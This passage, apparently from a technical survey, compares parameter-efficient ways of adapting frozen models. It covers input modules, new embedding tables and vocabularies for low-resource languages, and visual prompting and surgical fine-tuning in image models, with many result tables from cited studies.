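ADePT failed in two other settings. With 4, 16 or 32 training examples of the 28-question task, it scored between 32.1% and 39.5%, while DePT scored between 75.0% and 82.1%. Small training sets don't always make it fail, since it did better than every other method on yes-or-no questions with equally few examples. ADePT and DePT both failed when trained on 7,473 school word problems with Llama 3. Tang and colleagues suggest that a shallow network can't fit the offsets that a large vocabulary and a large data set require.

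### What a token-by-token module cannot do

The module gives a token the same new vector wherever it appears. It can give the byte E0, which Odia shares with Thai and Tamil, a better vector on average, but it can't give E0 one vector before an Odia byte and another before a Thai one. The frozen layers still have to combine the bytes into words.

The module can't separate two tokens with identical embeddings, because it gives identical outputs for identical inputs. If the embeddings are only very close, as they may be for tokens that rarely appeared in pretraining, the module could separate them with large weights, but only if the training examples strongly favored doing so.

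Input-tuning also adds no vocabulary. The Odia word for "language" is still twelve tokens. A long document takes up as much of the context window as before, and the soft prompt takes up another 100 positions. Giving a language its own tokens requires changing the embedding table.

The new vector depends only on the token, so an operator can compute it once for each vocabulary entry and store the results, as Tang and colleagues point out. For T5-Large, that replacement table would have about 33 million numbers, roughly eight times the size of the module, but it would remove the extra computation. The module also changes the vectors of tokens that never occurred in the training examples, since they pass through the same two matrices. A restaurant name absent from the training set gets a shift learned from other words, which may not suit it.

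### Other modules at the input

Other researchers have put small trained networks in front of a frozen model for various reasons. AdaLink, from *Non-Intrusive Adaptation* (2023), passes the input embeddings through a low-rank network that also starts at zero, and its results came close to full fine-tuning as the models grew. It is easier to deploy than LoRA because the operator doesn't have to change the transformer layers or their computation. Mikaberidze, Saghinadze and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Prompt Encoder for Low-Performing Languages*, use a small network to produce the soft prompt and leave the input tokens unchanged. Roopa and Roopa (2026), in *Privacy-preserving inference on hosted models*, trained a module with attention, also starting at zero, to disguise prompts from the company hosting the model. The module lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 1.5 points, and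 a simple attack still recovered the text.

In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) describe a "layer adapter" with a different purpose. They copy the model's bottom layer, place the copy before the original layers and train only the copy. The last matrix in its attention step and the last in its feed-forward step start at zero, so the copy initially passes the embeddings through unchanged. Unlike input-tuning's module, it contains attention, so it can use context. It is also much larger, with 222 million trained weights, or about 3% of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model.

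When the model runs, the embeddings take two paths, one through the adapter and one straight into the original layers. Each path ends in a score for every possible next token, and the model combines them:

**score = λ · (adapter path) + (1 − λ) · (original path)**

If a token scores 2 on the original path and 3 on the adapter path, its combined score is 2.5 at λ = 0.5 and 4 at λ = 2. A user can turn the adapter's influence up or down without retraining. Zhu and colleagues trained the adapter on short mathematical solutions, so raising λ shortens the model's reasoning. Setting λ below zero made the 7-billion-parameter model reason at even greater length and raised its scores on three sets of mathematics problems by nearly 4% on average. Running both paths doubles the memory the model needs for the text it has already processed and slows it down.

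They also trained the adapter on human preferences between answers. On Arena-Hard, a set of demanding user requests, the Qwen model's win rate was 45.1% with the adapter, 45.5% with full fine-tuning, 41.5% with rank-8 LoRA, and 42.5% with rank-128 LoRA. When the adapter started from random weights instead of the identity, the win rate was only 36.1%, which supports An and colleagues' choice of a zero start. The adapter's good results also show that attention in an input module doesn't always hurt performance, so An and colleagues' self-attention version may have failed because of their specific design or tasks.

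A test on Llama 3.1 suggests why a change so close to the input can be so effective. Training only the bottom layer gave a win rate of 24.8% on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.2% for training only the top layer and 26.2% for full fine-tuning. But Arena-Hard consists of ordinary requests to a chat model, and Zhu and colleagues did not test inputs unlike the pretraining text. The adapter also did badly on conversations longer than the single exchanges in its training data. On the Qwen model, it tied with full fine-tuning on the first answer, but on the answer to a follow-up question it averaged 6.70 out of 10, compared with 7.80 for full fine-tuning.

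## New embeddings and new vocabulary

Developers can retrain the embedding table, add rows for new tokens, or build a new table for a new tokenizer, while keeping most of the transformer layers frozen. This usually means training many more parameters than placing a small module after the existing table, but it also works when the tokenizer cannot represent the text at all.

### Scripts the tokenizer cannot read

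Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues (2020), in *UNKs Everywhere*, adapted the multilingual model mBERT to 17 languages and made a separate vocabulary of 10,000 tokens for each. Five of the languages (Amharic, Tibetan, Khmer, Divehi and Sinhala) use scripts that were absent from mBERT's pretraining text. For these five, mBERT's tokenizer would turn 66% to 86% of the new tokens into unknown markers.

The researchers froze mBERT's layers and trained a new table together with small adapters on each language's Wikipedia. They then tested the models on finding names in text, with labelled examples only in English, Chinese, Japanese or Arabic. The table gives average F1 scores, where 100 is perfect:

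| Method | Known languages (3) | New languages, known scripts (9) | New scripts (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, full fine-tuning on the labelled examples | 55.3 | 35.1 | 6.6 |
| Adapters, old table | 60.6 | 52.2 | 18.9 |
| Adapters, new table from random values | 59.1 | 39.0 | 48.1 |
| Adapters, new table, shared tokens copied | 64.5 | 51.0 | 52.5 |

On the new scripts, replacing the embedding table raised the score from 18.9 to 48.1, even when the new vectors started as random numbers. The adapters in the second row include a trained module that transforms the old embeddings, much as input-tuning does. This module can do little once the tokenizer has discarded the text.

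Starting the new embeddings from random values lowered scores for languages in familiar scripts. Māori fell from 50.6 to 7.3 and Wolof from 55.5 to 5.1. Both use the Latin alphabet, which the old embedding table already covered well. Copying the old vectors of all tokens that appear in both vocabularies, such as digits, single letters and common names, brought Wolof back to 50.1 but Māori only to 32.2.

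Pfeiffer and colleagues also compressed the table by approximating mBERT's old table *X* as a product *FG*, where *F* has 100 numbers per token and *G* converts those to the 768 that the model takes as input. A new language needs only its own *F*, about 1 million numbers instead of 7.68 million. With random starting values, this raised the average on familiar scripts from 39.0 to 44.8. With copied vectors, it gave no gain on the new scripts. A larger *F*, with 300 numbers per token, did worse in most languages.

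The name-finding scores probably make all these methods look better than they are, because many of the longest shared tokens are names in Latin letters, which a model can recognise without understanding the sentence around them. In Amharic parsing, the new table with copied vectors raised the share of words attached to the correct head word from 14.0% to 34.0%, but the share that also had the correct grammatical relation rose only from 7.7% to 9.9%.

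### Embeddings, adapters or every weight

Newer tokenizers fall back on bytes, so they lose no text and a new embedding table is optional. Two 2022 studies by the BigScience project, which built BLOOM, compared ways of adding a language to such a model. In *Adapting BigScience Multilingual Model to Unseen Languages*, Yong and Nikoulina (2022) used a forerunner of BLOOM that had 1.3 billion weights and covered 13 languages. They made new vocabularies for German and Korean and trained on 100,000 text samples in each language.

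The test was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, with three possible answers, after training on labelled examples in English or in the target language:

| Trained part | German, English examples | German, German examples | Korean, English examples | Korean, Korean examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 67.4% | – | – |
| Embeddings only | 50.7% | 74.3% | 45.6% | 53.4% |
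| Embeddings, then adapters | 50.5% | 69.9% | 40.4% | 51.8% |
| Both together | 58.4% | 73.3% | 49.7% | 55.7% |

Training the embeddings and adapters together worked best when the labelled examples were in English. With German examples, training only the embeddings did slightly better, so adapters mattered mostly for transferring a skill between languages. The two-stage method did worst in most columns, but it trained the embeddings and the adapters for only 25,000 steps each, while joint training trained both for 50,000.

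The model also had a table of vectors that mark each token's position. Retraining these along with the token vectors and adapters raised the German score with English examples to 64.9%. Retraining them in an earlier saved version of the model raised the Korean score with Korean examples from 50.8% to 63.5%. The effect is surprisingly large for such a tiny table. Many later models, including BLOOM, do not have one.

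In *BLOOM+1*, Yong, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2022) also tried continued pretraining of every weight. They adapted BLOOM models of 560 million to 7.1 billion weights to eight languages, again with at most 100,000 samples each, and tested them with prompts alone. They kept BLOOM's vocabulary, and in the adapter runs they froze the embedding table and trained a small module on its output.

Continued pretraining worked best at 560 million weights, and adapters worked best from 3 billion upwards. The larger models still learned the language with continued pretraining. On Russian, it reached a lower perplexity than adapters but scored worse on the tasks, as Elhady and colleagues also found with Basque. Yong and colleagues then matched Russian sentences to their English translations by comparing the models' internal vectors. After continued pretraining the smallest model was the most accurate,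 whereas with adapters accuracy rose with size. They suggest that a large model has room to store Russian separately from English, so it reuses less of what it has already learned.

The fixed amount of data may also explain the reversal. In Liu and colleagues' formula, the number of examples at which full fine-tuning overtakes a small update grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights in the model. The largest BLOOM model in the study has 13 times as many weights as the smallest, so 100,000 samples could be enough for full fine-tuning to overtake on the smallest model but far too few on the largest.

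The amount of data also affected whether adaptation helped at all. After adaptation on 1,000 or 10,000 samples, the 3-billion-weight model did worse than the original on some Russian and Turkish tasks. Yong and colleagues estimate that adaptation needs about 100 million tokens, which many small languages do not have. Performance on Guarani, for which they had only 30,000 sentences, improved only in the larger models.

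The two studies differ on whether the script matters. In the first, Korean gained less than German, but in the second, languages with new scripts gained as much as the others. The second model was trained on 46 languages instead of 13, and it did not have to learn an entire new embedding table from a small sample.

### A new table under frozen layers

The BLOOM studies did not put embedding-only training and training of every weight side by side. Downey, Blevins and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Structure Matters*, did so with XLM-R, a multilingual model similar to mBERT. For each of eight languages they made a vocabulary of about 32,800 tokens and trained for 100,000 steps on text in that language. In one version only the new table was trainable, and in the other the layers were too, after the first 10,000 steps. They then trained each model on labelled examples and measured how often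 it gave a word the correct part of speech:

| Language | Original XLM-R | New table only | Every weight | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 98.6% | 98.3% | 98.4% | 0.1 |
| Hebrew | 97.5% | 96.9% | 97.2% | 0.3 |
| Estonian | 95.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% | 0.6 |
| Basque | 95.1% | 95.1% | 96.0% | 0.9 |
| Armenian | 93.4% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 0.0 |
| Telugu | 83.8% | 86.2% | 86.9% | 0.7 |
| Northern Sámi | 71.2% | 73.6% | 92.1% | 18.5 |
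| Erzya | 56.3% | 48.6% | 76.1% | 27.5 |

Freezing the layers barely reduced performance in the six languages that XLM-R handled well, but reduced it a great deal in the two that it handled worst. Erzya, a language related to Finnish and spoken in Russia, was not in XLM-R's pretraining text. This comparison is some of the better evidence that a frozen model falls further behind on unfamiliar input, because the method, the number of steps and the test are the same in every row. It also suggests that good token vectors are not enough if the layers have never learned to combine words in the language.

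The size of the Erzya gap is less certain. Three of the embedding-only setups scored 48.6% or 48.7% on Erzya with almost no variation between seeds, which suggests the models learned nothing useful. With a different starting embedding table, the scores were 55.6% and 79.0%, still a gap of 23 points. For finding names, the gap was 8.2 points in Erzya and 0.3 to 1.6 points in the other languages. The least familiar languages probably also had the least text, so a poorly trained embedding table could explain part of the gap.

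A new vocabulary did not always help. When Downey and colleagues kept XLM-R's original vocabulary and trained every weight, the model reached 85.1% on Erzya, better than any version with a new vocabulary. Training it took two to three times as much computation, mostly because the original embedding table is large.

### Where the new vectors start

Training does not easily make up for a bad starting table. Downey and colleagues compared several starts on the name-finding test, where the original XLM-R averaged 90.5:

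| Starting values | New table only | Every weight |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 28.3 | 63.7 |
| Shared tokens copied, the rest random | 74.3 | 81.9 |
| Drawn to match each script | 74.6 | 85.9 |
| Drawn to match script and word position, shared tokens copied | 86.1 | 89.6 |
| FOCUS | 89.0 | 91.0 |

The methods in the third and fourth rows use the structure of the old embedding table. XLM-R's vectors cluster by script, and each cluster splits into tokens that begin a word and tokens that occur inside one. Downey and colleagues calculated the mean and spread of each cluster and drew the new vectors at random from the matching region. A new Cyrillic token therefore starts near the Cyrillic vectors that the frozen layers were trained on. FOCUS, a method by Dobler and de Melo, trains a small separate model on text in the new language to find which tokens shared by both vocabularies a new token resembles,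 then averages their old vectors.

FOCUS is best on average but may need more text than the simpler methods. On Erzya, starting from the script clusters mostly did better than FOCUS. *Vocabulary expansion through optimal initialization* (Linder, 2025), a KTH master's thesis, describes a study by Yamaguchi and colleagues that used only 30,000 sentences. In most tasks in that study, FOCUS did worse than averaging the vectors of the old tokens that made up each new one.

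Starting vectors can also be chosen by translation. Copying the vectors of tokens that two languages share can mislead. For example, the Dutch word "of" means "or". *Tik-to-Tok* (Remy, Delobelle and colleagues, 2023) instead used a bilingual dictionary and, for word fragments not in the dictionary, a model that compares short runs of letters. Each new vector is a weighted average of the vectors of its translations. The best match gets 30% of the weight, the second gets 10%, and all the candidates, including those two, share the other 60% equally. The Dutch fragment "Afrik" has three candidates, so its vector starts as 50% "Afric", 30% "Africa" and 20% "African".

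They tested this by converting a Dutch model to Frisian, a closely related language, with only 35 megabytes of text and all transformer layers frozen. The table shows the loss on predicting hidden tokens, where lower is better:

| Starting values | Before training | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.11 | 7.11 | 7.06 |
| Shared tokens copied | 7.34 | 5.22 | 5.02 |
| Dictionary | 6.56 | 4.45 | 4.23 |
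| Dictionary and letter model | 5.50 | 4.00 | 3.79 |

Every version improved by about 2 points and then nearly stopped improving, so most of the initial difference remained. A loss of 7.06 means the model gives the correct token a typical probability of about 1 in 1,200, and a loss of 3.79 means about 1 in 44.

Remy and colleagues also converted an English model to Dutch, using gigabytes of text. With only the embedding table and the output layer trained, the model scored 85.4 on judging whether one sentence follows from another and 86.0 on finding names. Training every weight afterwards raised the scores to 86.6 and 87.6. The frozen English layers therefore worked fairly well for Dutch, which is hard to square with the Erzya result. Dutch is close to English and had much more text than Erzya, and either could be the reason. Starting from a French model worked about as well as starting from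 a German one, which is some evidence against linguistic distance as the reason, although Remy and colleagues trained every weight in that comparison.

Linder dealt with a smaller problem, adding 800 tokens to a 7-billion-weight coding model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The old tokenizer splits "numpy", the name of a Python library, into "num" and "py". The model reads a passage once with the old tokens and once with the new one, and training adjusts only the new vectors until the two sets of predictions agree. Linder measures the disagreement between the old predictions *P* and the new ones *Q* as

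**D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) ln( P(i) / Q(i) )**

If the old tokens lead to probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for two possible next tokens, and the new token leads to 0.5 and 0.5, the disagreement is 0.08. It is zero when the probabilities match. This is self-distillation, because the model serves as its own teacher. Self-distillation cannot train the model to write the new token, since the old version never writes it. To train the model to do that, Linder copied the output vector of the first piece, "num", and trained the copy in the ordinary way.

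Training the new vectors in the ordinary way, starting from the average of their pieces, improved their predictions of the training text but increased the disagreement with how the model had processed the same words before. Linder reports that self-distillation gave the best results on about 2,000 programming problems, after further training of the whole embedding table and LoRA at rank 128. The added tokens came from common code that the model could already process in pieces, so the result may not carry over to a language it was never trained on.

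### Tajik and Arabic in 2026

Some developers now combine LoRA with a fully trainable embedding table. In *Soro*, Liashkov, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2026) adapted two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 to Tajik with 1.9 billion tokens of text. They used LoRA at rank 128 for the 12-billion-weight model and rank 64 for the 27-billion-weight one. They kept Gemma's tokenizer, which needs 2.38 tokens per Tajik word, fewer than the other tokenizers they compared, and trained the embedding table to make the existing word pieces suit Tajik better.

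The smaller model rose from 50.4% to 56.4% on multiple-choice tests in Tajik, and the larger one from 55.8% to 62.3%. Averaging in Gemma's original instruction-tuned weights, at 20% of the mix, added another 1.5 to 1.8 points. These comparisons are with the unadapted Gemma models, so they show that the whole recipe works but not how much the embedding table contributed.

Boukhalfa, Bouache and Dahmane (2026), in *AQL-Lite*, did measure the contribution of each part, on the same 12-billion-weight Gemma. They trained on 5 billion tokens, nearly all Modern Standard Arabic, and averaged four Arabic tests:

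| Trained part | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 66.91 |
| Last eight of 48 layers | 67.96 |
| rsLoRA in every layer | 70.88 |
| rsLoRA and embedding table | 71.52 |
| rsLoRA and last eight layers | 71.73 |
| rsLoRA, table and last eight layers | 73.19 |
| Every weight | 73.58 |

Adding the embedding table to rsLoRA raised the score by 0.64 points, about a quarter of the gap to full training. Adding it to the version that also trains the last eight layers raised the score by 1.46 points, but that step also changed the learning rates across layers. Each score comes from one run, and Boukhalfa and colleagues advise against reading much into differences below about a point. The small effect is plausible because Gemma 3 already handled Arabic and its Arabic vectors were probably decent. The choice of text mattered more than the table. With 1 billion tokens, filtered text gave an average score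 3.51 points higher than raw web text.

Full training worked best here on a large model, whereas adapters had worked best on the larger BLOOM models. Boukhalfa and colleagues had about fifty times as much text as Yong and colleagues, so the results differ in the direction we would expect from the data argument.

### What a full table costs

A table of 100,000 tokens with 4,096 numbers each has 409.6 million entries. On Llama-2-7B, whose vectors also have 4,096 numbers, LoRA on the attention and feed-forward matrices trains about 2.5 million numbers for each unit of rank. The table therefore costs as much as LoRA at rank 164:

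| Trained part | Trained numbers | Share of 7 billion weights | Equivalent LoRA rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 added rows | 3.3 million | 0.05% | 1 |
| LoRA at rank 16 | 40 million | 0.6% | 16 |
| Full table, 100,000 tokens | 410 million | 5.9% | 164 |
| Separate input and output tables | 819 million | 11.7% | 328 |

The last row applies to models that use separate tables to read tokens and to score the next token, such as DeepSeek's coding model. Gemma 3 uses one table for both.

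At two bytes per number, each adapted version needs about 820 megabytes for the table, compared with 80 megabytes for the rank-16 correction. During training, Adam typically also stores two four-byte running statistics per trained weight, which take 3.3 gigabytes for the table and would take 56 gigabytes for all 7 billion weights.

There is no agreed point at which a method stops being parameter-efficient, but in this example, most of the trained weights are in the embedding table, not the LoRA correction, when the rank is below 164. Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, and the embedding table of its 12-billion-weight version has 1.01 billion entries. Boukhalfa and colleagues calculate that LoRA would train the same number of weights at rank 247. In the smaller Soro model, about two thirds of the trained weights are therefore embeddings. In AQL-Lite, the table and the eight unfrozen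 layers contain 2.8 billion weights, or 23.8% of the model, before counting the LoRA correction. Training took 63 hours, compared with 24 for rsLoRA alone and 121 for training every weight.

The embedding table can make up most of a small model. XLM-R's original table holds 192 million of its 278 million parameters, so training only the embeddings with the old vocabulary would update 69% of the model. Downey and colleagues' smaller vocabulary cuts the table to about 25 million parameters. Pfeiffer and colleagues' compression would save even more with a large vocabulary. At 100 parameters per token, a 100,000-token table would need about 10.4 million trained parameters, roughly as many as LoRA at rank 4, but they tested it only on vocabularies of 10,000 tokens.

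Versions that differ only in their tokenizer and embedding table can share one copy of the frozen layers. With AQL-Lite, each version also needs its own copy of the last eight layers, which take up another 3.6 gigabytes.

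## Input prompts and first-layer tuning in image models

Image researchers have compared frozen and fully fine-tuned models on many datasets and plotted the results against each dataset's distance from the pretraining data. Similar plots for text cover far fewer datasets.

The image results may not carry over to text. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and multiplies each by the same matrix to get its vector. It has no vocabulary or tokenizer, so an unusual image can't map to a rarely trained embedding or be split into more pieces than a familiar image of the same size. In almost all the tasks below, the model also only has to pick one label from a fixed list, and most of the models have fewer than 100 million weights.

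### A learned border

Visual prompting changes the pixels before a frozen model receives them. Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, tested it mainly on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million images with captions. They resized each image to 224 by 224 pixels and added a trained pattern to a border 30 pixels wide. The pattern is the same for every image in a dataset and has 69,840 trained numbers. CLIP then picks the best match among sentences such as "This is a photo of a cat". The table gives accuracy on six of their 12 datasets:

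| Dataset | Classes | Frozen CLIP | With border | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 10 | 5.1% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
| Counting objects (CLEVR) | 8 | 20.2% | 81.4% | 94.4% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 10 | 40.0% | 96.4% | 97.9% |
| Textures | 47 | 43.0% | 57.1% | 72.3% |
| Flowers | 102 | 61.9% | 70.3% | 97.4% |
| Food | 101 | 79.8% | 78.9% | 80.5% |

OpenAI did not publish CLIP's training images, so Bahng and colleagues used ImageNet, a large photo collection, as a stand-in and measured each dataset's distance from it with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). The border generally helped more on datasets further from ImageNet, and SVHN and CLEVR were among the furthest. It helped less on datasets with more varied images, probably because one pattern has to suit every image.

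These gains are over the unadapted model, so they don't show whether the frozen model falls further behind full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning beat the border on all 12 datasets. It led by 7.3 points on SVHN and 13.0 on CLEVR, but its largest lead, 27.1 points, was on ordinary photographs of flowers. A dataset where CLIP starts badly also has more room to improve. On SVHN, CLIP started below the 10% expected from guessing, perhaps partly because the sentences matched the task poorly. When Bahng and colleagues varied the wording for the satellite images, the border helped more when the wording was worse.

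The same border did far worse on three models that had learned fixed lists of classes, averaging 26 to 33% accuracy against 83 to 85% for full fine-tuning. These models have no sentences to match, so the researchers assigned each new class to an arbitrary old one. In a small test with cats and dogs, a sensible assignment gave 100% accuracy and swapping the two classes gave 62.5%. A method that changes only the input depends heavily on whether the frozen output suits the task.

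*When Does Visual Prompting Outperform Linear Probing for Vision-Language Models?* (Tsao, Hsiung and colleagues, 2024) compares the border with linear probing, which trains only a new final layer, and introduces a score that estimates in advance which will do better. Its prediction was correct for 58 to 92% of 12 datasets, depending on the pretrained model. In one test, the researchers mixed house numbers, which are far from the pretraining data, with a growing number of texture classes, which are close to it. The score closely tracked the border's actual advantage. However, adding textures also increased the variety of the data and the number of labels, so distance from the pretraining data was not the only thing that changed.

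A border also changes only part of the image. The CLIP model that Bahng and colleagues used divides each image into 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and a 30-pixel border touches only the outer 24. The other 25 enter the model unchanged, as the input tokens do with a soft prompt. In *LoR-VP*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) instead cover the whole image with a pattern made by multiplying two thin matrices, as in LoRA. They report a gain of 3.1% over earlier visual prompts with one-eighteenth as many trained parameters.

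### Prompt tuning on 19 tasks

Han and colleagues put trained vectors in front of every layer of a vision transformer, making their method the image counterpart of prefix tuning. The model had 85.8 million weights and had been trained to classify the photos in ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. Each of the 19 tasks had 1,000 labelled images, and the researchers used 200 of them to choose the settings.

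Prompt tuning beat full fine-tuning on 16 of the 19 tasks. It won all eight tasks that were unlike the classification the model had learned, such as counting objects or judging distances, although one was a virtual tie at 58.2%. Among the other 11, which were closer to classification, full fine-tuning tended to win on datasets with a higher FID. Its three wins were on house numbers (87.3% against 82.5%), tissue slides from Patch Camelyon (81.2% against 77.9%) and, by 0.2 points, eye scans.

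Five more datasets of birds, flowers, dogs and cars fit the same pattern. Full fine-tuning won only on cars, which had the highest FID of the five. Even if distance did not matter, the one win would fall on the most distant dataset by chance one time in five.

With more training images, full fine-tuning overtook prompt tuning in 9 of the 12 cases that Han and colleagues plotted. Each cell gives the accuracy of prompt tuning first and full fine-tuning second:

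| Training images | House numbers | Counting objects | Everyday objects (CIFAR-100) | Scenes (SUN397) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 76.0 / 73.6 | 60.8 / 45.3 | 70.6 / 51.1 | 39.2 / 27.1 |
| 800 | 82.5 / 87.3 | 68.2 / 55.4 | 77.7 / 64.5 | 51.0 / 39.5 |
| 5,000 | 92.2 / 95.6 | 76.2 / 84.4 | 87.1 / 85.0 | 69.4 / 56.8 |
| 10,000 | 94.0 / 96.4 | 84.4 / 93.4 | 88.7 / 88.6 | 72.6 / 66.8 |

Full fine-tuning overtook with fewer than 800 images on house numbers, but on everyday objects it had only drawn level at 10,000. This fits Liu and colleagues' argument that full fine-tuning overtakes with less data when the frozen model is a worse match for the task. The number of classes could explain the difference just as well. With ten digits, full fine-tuning overtook at 40 to 80 images per class, and with 100 classes of everyday objects, it drew level at about 100 per class.

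On nearly all the tasks close to classification, test loss kept falling for both prompt tuning and full fine-tuning, so overfitting does not explain most of prompt tuning's wins there. Han and colleagues also tried adding prompts and training them together with all the model's weights. On the seven sets of ordinary photographs, this averaged 72.8%, compared with 75.2% for full fine-tuning and 79.5% for prompts alone. They conclude that preserving the original features matters.

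The 16 wins depend heavily on the pretrained model, although the main text of the paper reports similar patterns with others. The appendix repeats the comparison with Swin, another kind of transformer, and with two models that learned without labels. MoCo learned to match altered copies of the same picture, and MAE learned to fill in hidden patches:

| Pretrained model | Tasks won by prompt tuning | House numbers, prompt tuning | House numbers, full fine-tuning |
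|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, with labels | 16 of 19 | 82.5% | 87.3% |
| Swin, with labels | 6 of 19 | 86.4% | 89.4% |
| Vision transformer, MoCo | 4 of 19 | 57.8% | 89.8% |
| Vision transformer, MAE | 4 of 19 | 19.4% | 86.6% |

Full fine-tuning did best on all eight counting and distance tasks with each of the last three models, so the claim that prompt tuning suits a very different task holds only for the first. The result for house numbers is the same in every row. For each task, prompt tuning trains the same share of the model in MoCo and MAE, which suggests the researchers did not choose prompt lengths separately for the two models. This may have widened the gaps.

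Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, ran more than a dozen PEFT methods on the same 19 tasks and tuned the settings of each with care. Their results for a model of the same size, also pretrained on ImageNet-21k, include:

| Method | House numbers | Tissue slides | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained vectors at the input only | 77.0% | 81.8% | 67.3% |
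| Trained vectors at every layer | 85.6% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| LoRA | 88.5% | 87.5% | 76.5% |
| Bias terms only | 91.2% | 86.7% | 75.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 88.9% | 81.6% | 70.0% |

Bias terms are the constants that a layer adds to its output, about 0.1 million numbers in this model. On the tissue slides, the prompts were 3.3 points behind full fine-tuning in Han and colleagues' runs but 4.8 points ahead here. Full fine-tuning still beat the prompts on house numbers, but LoRA matched full fine-tuning there and tuning the bias terms beat it. The prompts' loss on house numbers therefore seems to come from a weakness of prompts rather than from freezing the model. On average, vectors at the input alone did worse than full fine-tuning and vectors at every layer did not, as Li and Liang had found on the restaurant entries.

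Mai and colleagues also found that PEFT matched or beat full fine-tuning when training images were plentiful, but Han and colleagues found that full fine-tuning overtook prompts. The choice of PEFT method might explain the difference.

### Training across many devices

In federated learning, many devices train copies of a model on their own data and send the updates to a server, which averages them. Sun, Khalid and colleagues (2022), in *Conquering the Communication Constraints to Enable Large Pre-Trained Models in Federated Learning*, split each dataset among 64 devices and used eight of them in each round. They ranked three datasets by how far their centre lay from that of ImageNet-21k in a projection of the model's features. The table runs from the nearest to the furthest:

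| Method | Satellite scenes | Everyday objects | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 91.5% | 91.7% | 85.4% |
| Bias terms only | 89.0% | 90.8% | 85.5% |
| Trained vectors at every layer | 83.4% | 89.8% | 86.5% |
| Adapters | 87.2% | 87.7% | 78.7% |

Sun and colleagues report that full fine-tuning does worse relative to prompts as the gap between the pretraining data and the new data widens, the opposite of what An and colleagues found for text. Its lead over prompts shrank from 8.1 points to 1.9, and then it fell 1.1 points behind. They suggest that full fine-tuning overfits on distant data and damages features that are still useful. In federated learning, each device also trains on its own unrepresentative sample, which makes overfitting more likely.

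The evidence for this trend is thin. The 1.1-point loss is smaller than the 2.4-point standard deviation of the full fine-tuning score over three runs. Adapters showed the opposite trend, going from 4.3 points behind full fine-tuning on the satellite scenes to 6.7 behind on the tissue slides. The ranking is also odd, since it puts satellite images closer to ordinary photographs than pictures of everyday objects are. The datasets also differ in their number of classes (45, 100 and 2), and the researchers spread the tissue slides more evenly among the devices than the other images.

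Outside images, *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with adapters that add 5% more parameters, using 1,000 training samples and networks that approximate aerodynamics simulations. When the new task differed in its physics as well as its shapes, full fine-tuning's lead in prediction error grew from 0.0024 to 0.0043 under one way of allocating the samples and shrank from 0.0025 to 0.0009 under another. Each figure comes from a single draw of the data, but the contrast suggests that the mix of training examples can affect whether the gap grows with distance from the pretraining data.

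### Training only one part of the network

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, froze everything except one part of a network and asked which part was best to train. They first trained each network fully on one dataset, then adapted it with a small labelled set from a changed version. For example, one network learned to sort 50,000 small photographs into ten classes and then trained on 1,000 corrupted ones. Which part worked best depended on the kind of change:

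| Change | Example | Best part to train | That part alone | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Corrupted photographs | First block | 82.8% | 79.9% |
| Features | Same classes, new subtypes | Middle block | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| Output | Same photographs, class labels reversed | Last layer | 93.8% | 85.9% |

They also adapted a CLIP vision transformer to two natural changes. One dataset has tissue slides from different hospitals, where lighting and preparation vary. The other has satellite images from different regions and years, labelled by type of building or land use:

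| Trained part | Hospital slides | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 35.5% |
| Embedding layer | 95.6% | 36.0% |
| First three blocks | 92.5% | 39.8% |
| Last three blocks | 87.5% | 44.9% |
| Last layer | 90.1% | 36.9% |
| Every weight | 92.3% | 38.9% |

For the hospital slides, training only the matrix that turns patches into vectors worked better than training every weight. For the satellite images, training that matrix had almost no effect, and training the last three blocks worked best. Lee and colleagues interpret the hospital shift as a change in input and the satellite shift as a change in features, since buildings differ in shape and spacing between regions. They made this interpretation after seeing the results, and nobody has a measure that would distinguish the two kinds of shift beforehand.

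In a more controlled test, the researchers damaged one part of a trained network with random noise and then compared the effects of retraining different parts. When the noise was in the first block, retraining only that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, while retraining every weight (full fine-tuning) restored it to only 87.8%. When the noise was in any later part, full fine-tuning came within one percentage point of the best option. Full fine-tuning therefore seems to work worst when the damage is near the input.

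The size of the advantage depends on the training method. The gaps on the hospital and satellite images were smaller with AdamW, a common variant of the Adam optimizer. *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (2022) recommends the opposite approach, freezing the embedding layer, which holds about 0.7% of a vision transformer's parameters, and training the rest. It does so because plain gradient descent did worse than AdamW on models whose embedding layer received large gradients. Small changes to the layer may still help, though changing it too much does harm.

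### Why the first layer can be enough

Lee and colleagues explain their results with a network of two layers:

**f(x) = vᵀ ReLU(Bx)**

Suppose every new input is a transformed version of an old one, *x′ = Ax*, where the matrix *A* is invertible, and the correct answers stay the same. Brightness changes and some kinds of blur are of this type. Replacing the first layer *B* with *BA*⁻¹ undoes the change exactly, so the last layer *v* receives the same numbers as before.

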